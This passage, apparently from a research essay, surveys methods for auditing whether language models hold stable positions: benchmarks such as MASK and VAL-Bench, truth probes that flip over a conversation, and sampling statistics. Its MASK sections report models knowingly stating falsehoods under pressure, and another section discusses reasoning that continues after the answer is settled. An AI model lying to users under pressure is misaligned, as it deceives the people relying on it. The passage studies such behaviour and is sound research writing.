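A model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, because the test starts only from correct answers. Li and colleagues agree that a good model should correct its mistakes, but PWC can't measure this. To apply PWC to E, an auditor would have to count the rounds in which the model still supports legalisation, and the score would then penalise a withdrawal made for an excellent reason as heavily as any other.

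### Questions on which every option is correct

In tests with right answers, a model may also contradict itself because it is bad at the task. For example, it may get a sum right and then make an arithmetic mistake when it checks the working, so that its two answers conflict. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, a paper at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which any option the model chooses is correct, and testing whether the model's belief stayed the same as the context grew. This design also lets them separate inconsistency from reasoning failures and biases.

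Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text did, but it also increased the models' logical failures. They conclude that consistent beliefs and text that looks consistent do not necessarily occur together. An auditor should therefore be careful about inferring from a well-argued E that reasoning led the model to abandon A. She also has no answer key for assisted dying, so a test that does not need one suits her better than a test of accuracy.

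### Long conversations and long documents

A model's answers can change after it talks or reads for a while, even if no one presses it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models the same question before and after a conversation or a research task. In the conversations, a second model argued with the first or tried to persuade it for ten rounds, on moral dilemmas and on requests that raise safety concerns. In the other tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words by political and historical writers or researched them online, and then answered questions on subjects such as gun control.

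The researchers separately recorded the model's stated answer and its behaviour, meaning the action it chose in a task where each option implied a stance. The table shows how often each changed, with behaviour in brackets. The persuasion column covers attempts that relied on information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% (41%) | 73% (43%) | 14% (10%) | 2% (10%) |
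| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% (40%) | 27% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 11% (15%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% (24%) | 38% (25%) | 12% (9%) | 10% (8%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% (18%) | 24% (19%) | 7% (16%) | 5% (11%) |

To interpret these figures, we need to know how often the answers would have changed anyway. If a model endorses a statement in 70 per cent of runs, two independent runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time. GPT-5's stated answers changed in only 2 per cent of cases after research, so its answers to the political questions can't have varied much by chance. But the debates used other questions, on which models from different companies often disagree, and GPT-5's answers to those may have been less settled from the start.

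Comparing types of persuasion is a rough way to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of pressure. If a model responds to reasons, information should change its answer more often than the opinions of prominent people do. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated answer in 27 per cent of cases when the other model used information and in 15 per cent when it relied on prominent people. For GPT-5 the figures were 73 and 64 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer equally often in response to both, and DeepSeek V3.1 changed slightly more often in response to prominent people. This suggests that, at least in the last two models, many of the changes had little to do with the quality of the reasons.

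When Geng and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the stated answers of GPT-5 and Claude changed early, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. An auditor who tests the model's actions right after E may therefore find that it still acts on A, and wrongly conclude that the withdrawal was insincere.

### How MASK looks for lies

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed a method specifically for detecting knowingly false statements. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and that the model makes to get someone to accept it as true. To find out what the model believes, they ask it about the same fact in two settings.

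One of their examples concerns the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test runs roughly as follows:

1. In the pressure setting, the model gets a task that gives it a motive to deny the claim, such as writing publicity for a client who would benefit.
2. In the neutral setting, it answers a plain question about the poverty rate three times. For yes-or-no claims like this one, it also answers two indirect questions on related details.
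3. A judge model works out which answer each output gives, and a program compares them.

If the neutral answers agree and the statement under pressure contradicts them, the program records a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, it records that the model has no belief, so the example cannot count as a lie. It records evasive answers under pressure separately. The true rate was 11.4 per cent, but the program uses that figure only to measure accuracy. A model that wrongly believed the rate was 3 per cent, and said so both in the neutral setting and under pressure, would be inaccurate but honest.

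Checking the neutral answers for consistency removes many cases in which the model had no settled position. A model that answered yes or no at random would give five matching answers only one time in sixteen. If it answered yes 70 per cent of the time and the five answers were independent, it would pass about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵). So a few unsettled positions will still count as beliefs.

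Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the well-known models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but did not lie less. When people labelled 150 of the examples, their verdicts on lying matched the automated ones 86 per cent of the time.

For the benchmark, Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, rather than checking whether the model intends to mislead. They also left out matters of opinion, so the benchmark could not include A or E, though it could include a factual claim the model made in E.

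### When a prompt changes the belief

MASK assumes that a model under pressure still holds the belief it revealed in the neutral setting. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind object in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the pressuring prompt may have changed the belief. The model would then be saying what it believes in both settings, and the contradiction would not be a lie.

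Smith and colleagues describe a case in which a system prompt tells Google's model Gemini that it is Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then says that it is Qwen, although without the prompt it says that it is Gemini. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to override a model's training). They also considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, but when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it did not hold on to the identity in the same way. They conclude that the system prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than causing it to lie.

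Smith and colleagues suspect that MASK's own prompts often start a role-play instead. When one prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent questioned by the president, the model wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing its posture and voice. After MASK prompts, a message telling it to stop role-playing nearly always got it to identify itself as Gemini again. When asked to guess who would write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

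Ren and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that their prompts change beliefs. They excluded prompts that claim to offer new evidence and, where possible, set the examples in years that the training data covers. A client's wish for good publicity, for example, is not evidence about the poverty rate. But an operator's statement that a model is Qwen is some evidence about which model it is, so we may not learn much from the Gemini case about other kinds of belief.

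They also asked GPT-4o about its statements afterwards, in a message designed to remove the pressure. When evasive answers are excluded, its reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. If the pressure prompts had changed its beliefs as firmly as the Qwen prompt seems to have changed Gemini's, it should have kept defending its statements. But the follow-up message may have changed its beliefs back.

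The same result is a weaker reply to the charge of role-play, because an actor would also admit after the play that her lines were false. Ren and colleagues could say that a false press release does the same damage whether or not its author was playing a part. That is a fair defence of MASK as a measure of how readily models produce falsehoods under pressure, but it does not justify calling each of those falsehoods a lie.

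### Speaking and acting

Smith and colleagues also raise a difficulty that better prompts would not remove. We often find out what people believe by comparing what they say with what they do. If a man says the ice is safe but walks all the way round the lake, we judge his belief by what he does. A chatbot that only produces text has no separate actions to compare with its words. When it says one thing in a neutral setting and another under pressure, we have only the two statements, and it is not obvious why the neutral one should count as its belief.

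Not knowing what a model wants also makes it harder to infer what it believes. We can infer the man's belief from his route only because we assume he doesn't want to drown. Smith and colleagues point out that biologists can make similar assumptions about animals, which want food and safety, but that researchers still disagree about what drives, if any, to attribute to a language model.

Ren and colleagues could reply that they define belief as what a model says consistently when nothing pressures it to say otherwise. The definition is useful if those neutral answers predict what the model does elsewhere, which can be tested with models that can take actions. Suppose that, before the objection, the user had asked an assistant with access to her email to write to her member of parliament in a week's time in support of the bill. If the assistant still sends the letter after E, its action conflicts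 with its withdrawal. But it may only be carrying out an instruction she forgot to cancel.

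## Looking for the position inside the network

An auditor who can run a model on her own machines can examine both its statements and the numbers it computes to produce them. What she might find in those numbers depends on how the model stores information.

### Stored sentences and shared weights

A symbolic knowledge base stores each belief as a separate sentence, such as "Paris is in France". An auditor can look the belief up again, and an engineer can delete it without changing anything else. Prakken's commitment stores work the same way, as did many early models of human memory. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe one in which every remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Whenever this model answers a question, we can tell which propositions it used and which it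 didn't.

A language model has no such records. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and each weight affects how the model processes many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs.

They start from how we ordinarily talk about beliefs, as separate items that each have a content and can cause inferences and actions. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he slept at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used.

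Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the rest of the argument in four steps:

1. In a network of this kind, no separate, identifiable part represents any particular proposition.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition does not cause anything the network does.
3. Our ordinary view of the mind implies that particular beliefs do cause particular inferences and actions.
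4. So if networks of this kind are the best models of human thought, our ordinary view is false.

A false theory can still be about real things. Astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would instead turn out to be like caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat consisted of, which doesn't exist. Their reason is that nothing in the network resembles a belief closely enough. They admit that how close the resemblance must be is a judgement call.

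They defend only the conditional claim and take no side on whether human memory is such a network. Engineers built language models with shared weights, but part of a model could still represent a single proposition. The first step of the argument therefore needs evidence even for a chatbot.

### Whether a belief needs its own place

Egan rejects the move from the first step to the second, because something spread across a whole network can still have effects. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the gene's chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry. In the same way, a belief could be a real cause without having its own location in the network. Egan cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one distributed representation can be added or deleted.

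She also points out that we don't lose beliefs one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. How many beliefs he has lost depends on what counts as the same content, so anyone who demands one item per belief needs to settle that before looking for the items.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the third step. He holds that a belief is a pattern in a person's behavior that other people pick out to predict what she will do. It is not an internal cause, so it needs no separate item in the brain. An auditor who agrees can recognize the same position again without looking inside the network, as Smolin and Wilder did when they inferred a hidden number from sixteen answers. She could still ask whether a model ranked a bill last because of its subject or its drafting, but she would have to find out by rewriting the bill and asking again.

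Egan's view gives the auditor a reason to look inside the network and suggests where to look. A network's long-standing beliefs may lie in its connections, and the beliefs active at a given moment may lie in its current pattern of activity. The model had the same weights when it supported assisted dying as an assistant (output A) and when it opposed it as a hospice chaplain (output D), so any internal difference between the two is in the activity.

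### Reading off a direction for "true"

As a model processes each word piece, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that receives some of these numbers, but not the text, and estimates something about the text from them. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a fixed coefficient *w* and adds up the results:

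score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*, and probability of "true" = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

To fit the probe, researchers run the model on many statements they have labelled true or false, and adjust the probe's coefficients until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The coefficients define a direction in the space of activations, as a persona vector does for a character trait. The further a statement's activations lie along this direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

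Suppose a model had only two activations, and the fitted coefficients were 2 and −1, with *b* = 0. A statement with activations 1.5 and 1 would score 2, which gives a probability of 88 per cent. One with activations 0.5 and 2 would score −1, which gives 27 per cent.

### Probes that learned something else

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two well-known probing methods on LLaMA 30B. One of them, developed by Azaria and Mitchell, trains small neural networks on labelled statements about several topics, such as animals and cities, and tests them on a topic left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann's versions of these probes were right 69 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the topic and the layer.

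The training statements contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83 per cent to 37–41 per cent on the negated versions, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored a little under 20 per cent, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes with the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies added to the training data. These reached only 53–60 per cent on the negated facts.

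The other method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, make this quantity small:

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. A probe that detects truth would make both terms small, but so would one that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. The method found roughly the second kind of probe. At the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for the plain sentences and 0.04 for the negated ones, though only about half of each were true. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent. Burns and colleagues, who invented the method, had adjusted the activations to hide the grammatical difference,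 but the same adjustment did not prevent the problem here.

More negations in the training data would probably help. But researchers can train a labelled probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to check online. If a probe has learned to detect whether a statement is widely believed, it will pass tests on these statements but may fail on the disputed ones that an auditor cares about.

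Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. If your uncle's stock tips were always wrong, you could make accurate forecasts by reversing them, but your forecasts would not be his beliefs, and he would still buy the wrong shares. Similarly, a probe can extract correct answers from information that the model uses in some other way.

### Four conditions

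In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should have learned. | It marks "Paris is in Spain" as true. |
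| Coherence | It respects logic and does not depend on phrasing. | It marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false. |
| Uniformity | The same rule decodes it in every domain. | A probe fitted on cities fails on plants. |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output. | Changing the state makes no difference to what the model writes. |

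Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering the model's activations and checking whether its answers get worse. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

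To find a position again in another context, an auditor depends above all on uniformity. Suppose her probe classifies "assisted dying should be legal" as true in the conversation that produced A, and she then applies it to the chaplain's conversation. She can't tell from the result whether the same state is present unless the same rule decodes both conversations. If every context needed its own rule, she would have to fit a new probe each time, on examples whose status in that context she already knew.

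Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity across subjects, not across conversations. They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, partly because researchers had hardly begun to measure such stability. If a model stored truth along a single line but reversed its direction for some subjects, they would count that as two decoding rules.

Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth could differ even between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein see this as weak evidence against uniformity, but they reply that uniformity depends on the available methods, and that a more complicated rule might work where a single direction does not.

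Probes are harder to check on moral and political questions. An auditor can measure a probe's accuracy only on settled facts, so she has to fit it on facts about, say, capitals and planets and then apply it to statements about assisted dying. Even if the probe works consistently on factual statements, she has no correct answers to check whether its output means anything for a statement about what the law should be.

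### A direction that flips

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction for truth keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the true answer, and gave the model each question twice, once with each answer filled in. They then trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones using the model's activations at the word "Yes" or "No".

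To summarise the results, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, and added up the differences:

margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)]

If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 after the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", that question contributes 3 to the margin. A negative margin means that the probe scores false answers higher than true ones on average.

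In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin on other science questions turned negative. So the direction had not tracked truth itself, and may have tracked whichever answer the conversation called for. To rule this out, they fitted a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, labelled by the real facts. They used this more robust probe in the main experiments.

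They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had produced them. In one, from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative, even with the sturdier probe. The share of questions the model answered correctly changed in much the same way.

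| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 45% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

The researchers counted the model's denials of conscious experience as correct, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra results don't depend on that choice.

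The margin also flipped in a live conversation with Gemma about consciousness, so replaying a script was not the cause. In a staged debate between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Adding a final turn to the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, only partly restored the margin, which did not rise back above zero. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma. In the 4-billion version the margin barely changed, perhaps because that model makes less use of the preceding text.

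### Did the position change, or only the probe's meaning?

One explanation is that the model's position on chakras changed, and the probe recorded the change. Gemma's answers support this, since it got every chakra question wrong after the conversation. A broken probe would tend to give scores in no particular order and a margin near zero, but this one gave a reversed order. It also still read general facts correctly in the same conversation, so any fault in the probe would have to be limited to chakras.

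The probe could have been tracking the answers the chakra conversation called for rather than the truth. The opposite-day test showed that a direction that looks like truth may do this. Retraining fixed the problem for a conversation that reverses every answer, but the chakra conversation calls for false answers on a single topic, and nothing in the training data taught the probe to separate truth from expectation in a case like that. Pushing the model's activity along a related direction normally makes it answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the push made it answer "no" more often, but in the consciousness conversation a similar push had its usual effect.

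Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model was playing a role and its representations changed with the role. They point to the debate, where the margin changed with the speaker, and to the replayed scripts, which produced the flip even though Gemma had written none of the words. On this account, the model's knowledge did not change, so calling the flip a change of belief would be misleading.

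Their account fits the evidence well, but it doesn't settle the question for an auditor who uses "belief" to mean a state that explains and predicts outputs. The flipped reading matched the answers in that conversation, but all the test questions asked for a yes or a no, so she still needs to know whether it predicts other kinds of output. Suppose the user now mentions a high fever and asks whether to call a doctor or have his chakras realigned. If the advice follows the flipped answers, it makes sense to say that the model's position changed for the length of the conversation. If the model tells him to call a doctor, the flip may have affected only what the character says about chakras.

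The experiment also doesn't test the condition of use for the main probe. Lampinen and colleagues recorded the activations after they had supplied the answer, so the direction may reflect an answer without having helped to produce it. They acknowledge this and the small number of conversations they studied. They could repeat only the opposite-day test on Qwen3 14B, a model from another company, because that model answered the consciousness questions no better than chance to begin with.

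### Where the direction holds

Some results suggest that truth directions are at least partly stable. In the chakra conversation, the probe still separated true from false statements about basic science even though the model claimed to be a god. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model appear to write a science fiction story about people living inside the sun, its representations of the story's topic hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed them more, but much less than the conversations did. The experiments in which Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures also suggest some stability. Even the probes that failed on negation carried over fairly well from one topic to another.

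So a probe seems most reliable on plain facts that the conversation gives the model no reason to deny. An auditor hardly needs a probe for those, because she can usually get the answer by asking the model. She would want one for a long conversation in which a user has argued with the model about assisted dying, but that is closer to the conditions under which the direction flipped.

### Settling on an answer before stating it

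An auditor can avoid some of these problems by training a probe to predict what the model is about to say rather than what is true. The model's own final answers then serve as the labels, so she doesn't need an answer key.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two large models that write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they compared a probe's prediction of the final answer with another model's judgment of whether the text so far had reached an answer. Ordinary linear probes, which read one position at a time, did little better than chance, but a probe that learned which earlier positions to use succeeded.

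On a general knowledge test, the probe could often predict the answer from the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both began near chance and improved together for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS the probe still became somewhat more accurate than the reader. Boppana and colleagues call the early cases performative, because the model goes on writing as if it were undecided. That may be too harsh, since someone sure of an answer can still have good reason to check it.

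Their probe also meets a modest version of uniformity. They trained it on the general knowledge test and applied it to the science questions, and extra training on twenty of those questions made almost no difference. However, both tests offered four lettered options, so the probe may have learned only to detect which letter the model was about to give, and not the content of that answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the same thing without relying on a probe. They asked the small model Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to give its verdict at the end of a five-line reply. At every word piece before the verdict, they computed

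δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

from the probabilities the model gave to the two verdicts as continuations at that point. They say the model has committed once δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to 88 per cent, and the favoured answer never changes again before the verdict. On average this happened 17 to 31 word pieces before the verdict became readable. Part of the gap comes from the format, because a model that has worked out the sum by the third line has little left to decide. With stricter templates the gap was shorter.

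Commitment in this sense differs from the commitments in a commitment store, because the model hasn't yet said anything it could be held to. It also differs from knowledge, since the model can commit to a wrong answer. On a harder task, the model got 16 per cent of the answers wrong, and it had usually settled on the wrong answer before giving it.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for δ in the activations, and again no single direction worked everywhere. Probes fitted on one version of the task predicted δ within that version with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96. When the researchers fitted a probe without the reworded prompts and then tested it on them, the correlation fell to about 0.4. A probe trained on all the versions did well, so the information was present each time, but it lay in a different direction when the prompt changed. An auditor who fits a probe on one wording and finds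 nothing under another can't conclude that the position is gone.

These methods can reveal when an answer formed, but they can't always show that a position existed beforehand. In the earlier example, the auditor regenerated the answer to the user's question about assisted dying twenty times and got fourteen answers in favour and six against. All twenty runs started from the same context, so just before the first word their activations were identical apart from tiny rounding differences, and no probe could have told the fourteen from the six. At most, a probe could have read the 70 per cent probability of an answer in favour. Any run that later settled firmly on one side did so after its random draws had begun to differ from the others. By contrast, if the model is asked for the capital of France, a probe might read "Paris" before the first word, and every run would then give that answer.

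## Recording a system's positions in an audit

Most auditors can read only a model's outputs. Before collecting any, they must decide what each entry in their report will represent, such as one reply, a pair of replies to opposite questions, or a count over thousands of conversations. Published audits differ on this, and the same model can look consistent in one and inconsistent in another.

### Asking from both sides

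An opposed-pair audit asks a model about one issue twice, in questions that lean towards opposite sides, and a judge decides whether the model takes the same stance in both replies. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) built 114,745 such pairs for *VAL-Bench* from sections of the English Wikipedia with titles like "Criticism" or "Scandals". The open model Gemma 3 27B picked out the disagreements and wrote the questions. In one pair, the first question asks the model why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development.

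Gemma also served as the judge. It gave each pair of replies a score *s* from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement, with two exceptions. A pair scored 0 if the model refused to take a stance on one of the questions, and 2 if it refused both. The average becomes a percentage:

consistency = 25 × (average *s* + 2)

A model scores 0 on a pair of questions if it condemns sweatshops in one reply and defends them in the other, 100 if it condemns them in both, and 50 if it answers one question and refuses the other.

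Gupta and colleagues checked the judge on four sets of artificial replies whose correct scores they knew, and had people label fifty pairs from each set. On replies written to agree, the people's labels gave a score of 99 and the judge's gave 82. On replies written to contradict each other, the people's labels gave 3 and the judge's gave 8. If the judge makes the same mistakes on real replies, a model with perfectly steady views would score only about 82.

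Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 66 and 69. The best chat model from another company, Qwen3 235B, scored 43, and GPT-4o scored 25. A model with no training as an assistant came last with 7, because it nearly always argued for whatever the question assumed. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3 235B's score to 57 but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's.

A low score doesn't necessarily show that a model contradicts itself. Gemma was instructed to write interview questions for people who already hold each view, so a model that answers both may be speaking for each side because the user asked it to. However, the system prompt included an instruction to answer honestly, and the questions contain the phrase "you believe". The views in each pair also have to be real opposites for a low score to show a contradiction. Someone could sincerely answer both questions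 if she thought that sweatshops harm their workers and that poor countries still need sweatshops to develop.

Some disagreement may also be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once. The low randomness limits this problem, but an auditor could measure it by asking the *same* question twice and seeing how often the replies disagree.

### A model that never takes sides

The judge gave its highest score, 92, to one of the artificial sets, in which every reply was a refusal. A program that declined to take a stance on every question would therefore have scored higher than all the models.

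The rule behind this is reasonable but limited. Two refusals don't contradict each other, and an empty commitment store can't contain a contradiction. But Walton's complaint about Hamblin's game, that a player could answer "no commitment" to everything, applies here too. An auditor can learn from a score of 92 that the program is consistent, but not what it would advise a legislator to do.

Gupta and colleagues say that refusals cause much of the variation between models, but in their figures, refusals seem to explain little of Claude's lead. Claude Haiku 3.5 refused both questions in 15 per cent of pairs and one question in 30 per cent. Excluding those pairs would raise its average slightly, to about 71. The same calculation gives 69 for Claude Sonnet 4, which refused much less often.

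The figures don't distinguish a firm stance from a balanced one, because two replies that lay out both sides without refusing also count as consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 also answered both questions in 15 per cent of pairs by saying that it had too little information. Publishing three figures for each model would be more useful: the share of pairs in which it took the same side twice, the share in which it switched sides, and the share in which it took no side at least once.

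### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

The companies that build chatbots also test them for political bias, and their tests reward different behaviour. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each reply separately, from 0 for objective to 1 for very biased. It checks for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, dismissing the user's view, amplifying that view, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

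A model that gave every user the same opinion on abortion would lose marks each time on OpenAI's bias test. OpenAI found that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3, which scored 0.107 and 0.138. The models were less neutral when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real replies show signs of political bias, and notes that this partly reflects how rarely people ask slanted political questions. The rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01 per cent of all replies would be one in ten of the political ones.

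Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts on 150 topics, with tasks such as writing a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies have similar depth, engagement and evidence. It also records how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses. Two equally good essays on opposite sides get full marks for even-handedness but would score 0 on VAL-Bench.

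| Model | Consistency in VAL-Bench | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 89 |

Anthropic's audit treats an essay written on request as a service to the user, and Anthropic thinks Claude should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints. VAL-Bench treats the essay as the model's own stance. Claude Opus 4.1 does well on both audits, which is possible because "argue that" and "explain why you believe" are different requests, and a model can comply with one and resist the other. Anthropic also ran Claude with the system prompt from its own website, which asks for balance, but ran GPT-5 without one. The wording of a system prompt can affect the answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many models more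 neutral in a way that more users trusted.

Graders also disagree about neutrality. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same replies, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness in 92 per cent of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed in 85 per cent. The two models differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and people differed. Claude marked such pairs down because that reply didn't do what the user asked.

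In Anthropic's 2025 test of political even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46 per cent of its replies, more often than any other model tested. Such caveats may make a model fairer, but they also make it harder for a judge to tell which side a reply supports.

None of this shows whether Claude has political positions. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained it on traits that include the statement "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". An auditor could record that reticence as a position in its own right, namely that an assistant shouldn't take sides on abortion, and test whether Claude still holds it in another language or when a user persists. Anthropic's test can't be used to check this because it covers only one reply to one short prompt.

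A different kind of audit varies the user. In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, and repeated the request with descriptions of 100 different people who might be asking. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured how close the lists were. The models scored from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 would mean no measurable difference. It is hard to tell from such a score whether a model's commitments changed, because two answers can score lower for listing different facts that are all true, and answers that contradict each other can still score high if they differ only by a "not".

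### Counting values

Some researchers count the values a model expresses rather than recording its positions on particular questions. *Values in the Wild* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 300,000 conversations with an AI system and produced a taxonomy of about 3,000 values. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, the models often emphasised helpfulness, professionalism and transparency.

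Gupta and colleagues made a smaller count, using a method that loses information along the way. A language model read 22,950 of their questions and named the values that each might bring out in a reply, producing over 34,000 labels. A second program turned the labels into lists of numbers, and a clustering method sorted these into 1,000 groups of similar ones. Finally, a language model marked which of the values expected for a question appeared in each reply.

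Each group replaces an average of 34 labels with one. The group for putting tradition first covers both the revival of the Irish language and policies against LGBTQ+ people. A model could support the first and oppose the second, and a count of how often it "prioritised tradition" would not show this. Similarly, an essay for assisted dying and an essay against it could both add to the total for compassion.

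A value like compassion isn't a proposition, so a model can't contradict it the way it can contradict a claim about the law. A count of the values a model expresses also depends on what people ask. If most users want help with emails and code, helpfulness and professionalism will rank near the top whatever the model's position on euthanasia. The count therefore describes the general character of the model's work, and an auditor who wants to know the model's position on a law has to ask about that law.

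### How much twenty samples can show

When an auditor regenerates an answer twenty times and finds fourteen in favour, 70 per cent is only an estimate of the model's endorsement rate. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, after the statistician Edwin Wilson. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of samples and *z* is 1.96, the limits of the 95 per cent interval are

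[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For fourteen out of twenty, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 48 to 85 per cent. If the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. This interval includes 50 per cent, so she can't quite rule out that the model is evenly split.

| Answers in favour | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
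|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21–100% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63–76% |

A model that gives the same answer in all twenty samples could still give the opposite answer to one user in seven. Taking two hundred samples greatly narrows the range of plausible rates and usually costs little.

The interval covers only random sampling error within one context. It doesn't account for a judge that misreads some answers, or for the possibility that another wording would produce a different rate. If the rate is 90 per cent under one wording and 50 per cent under another, ten thousand samples of the first would give a very precise estimate but still mislead anyone who wanted to know about users in general. It is better to spread the samples over several wordings and report each rate.

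### What a model says it wants

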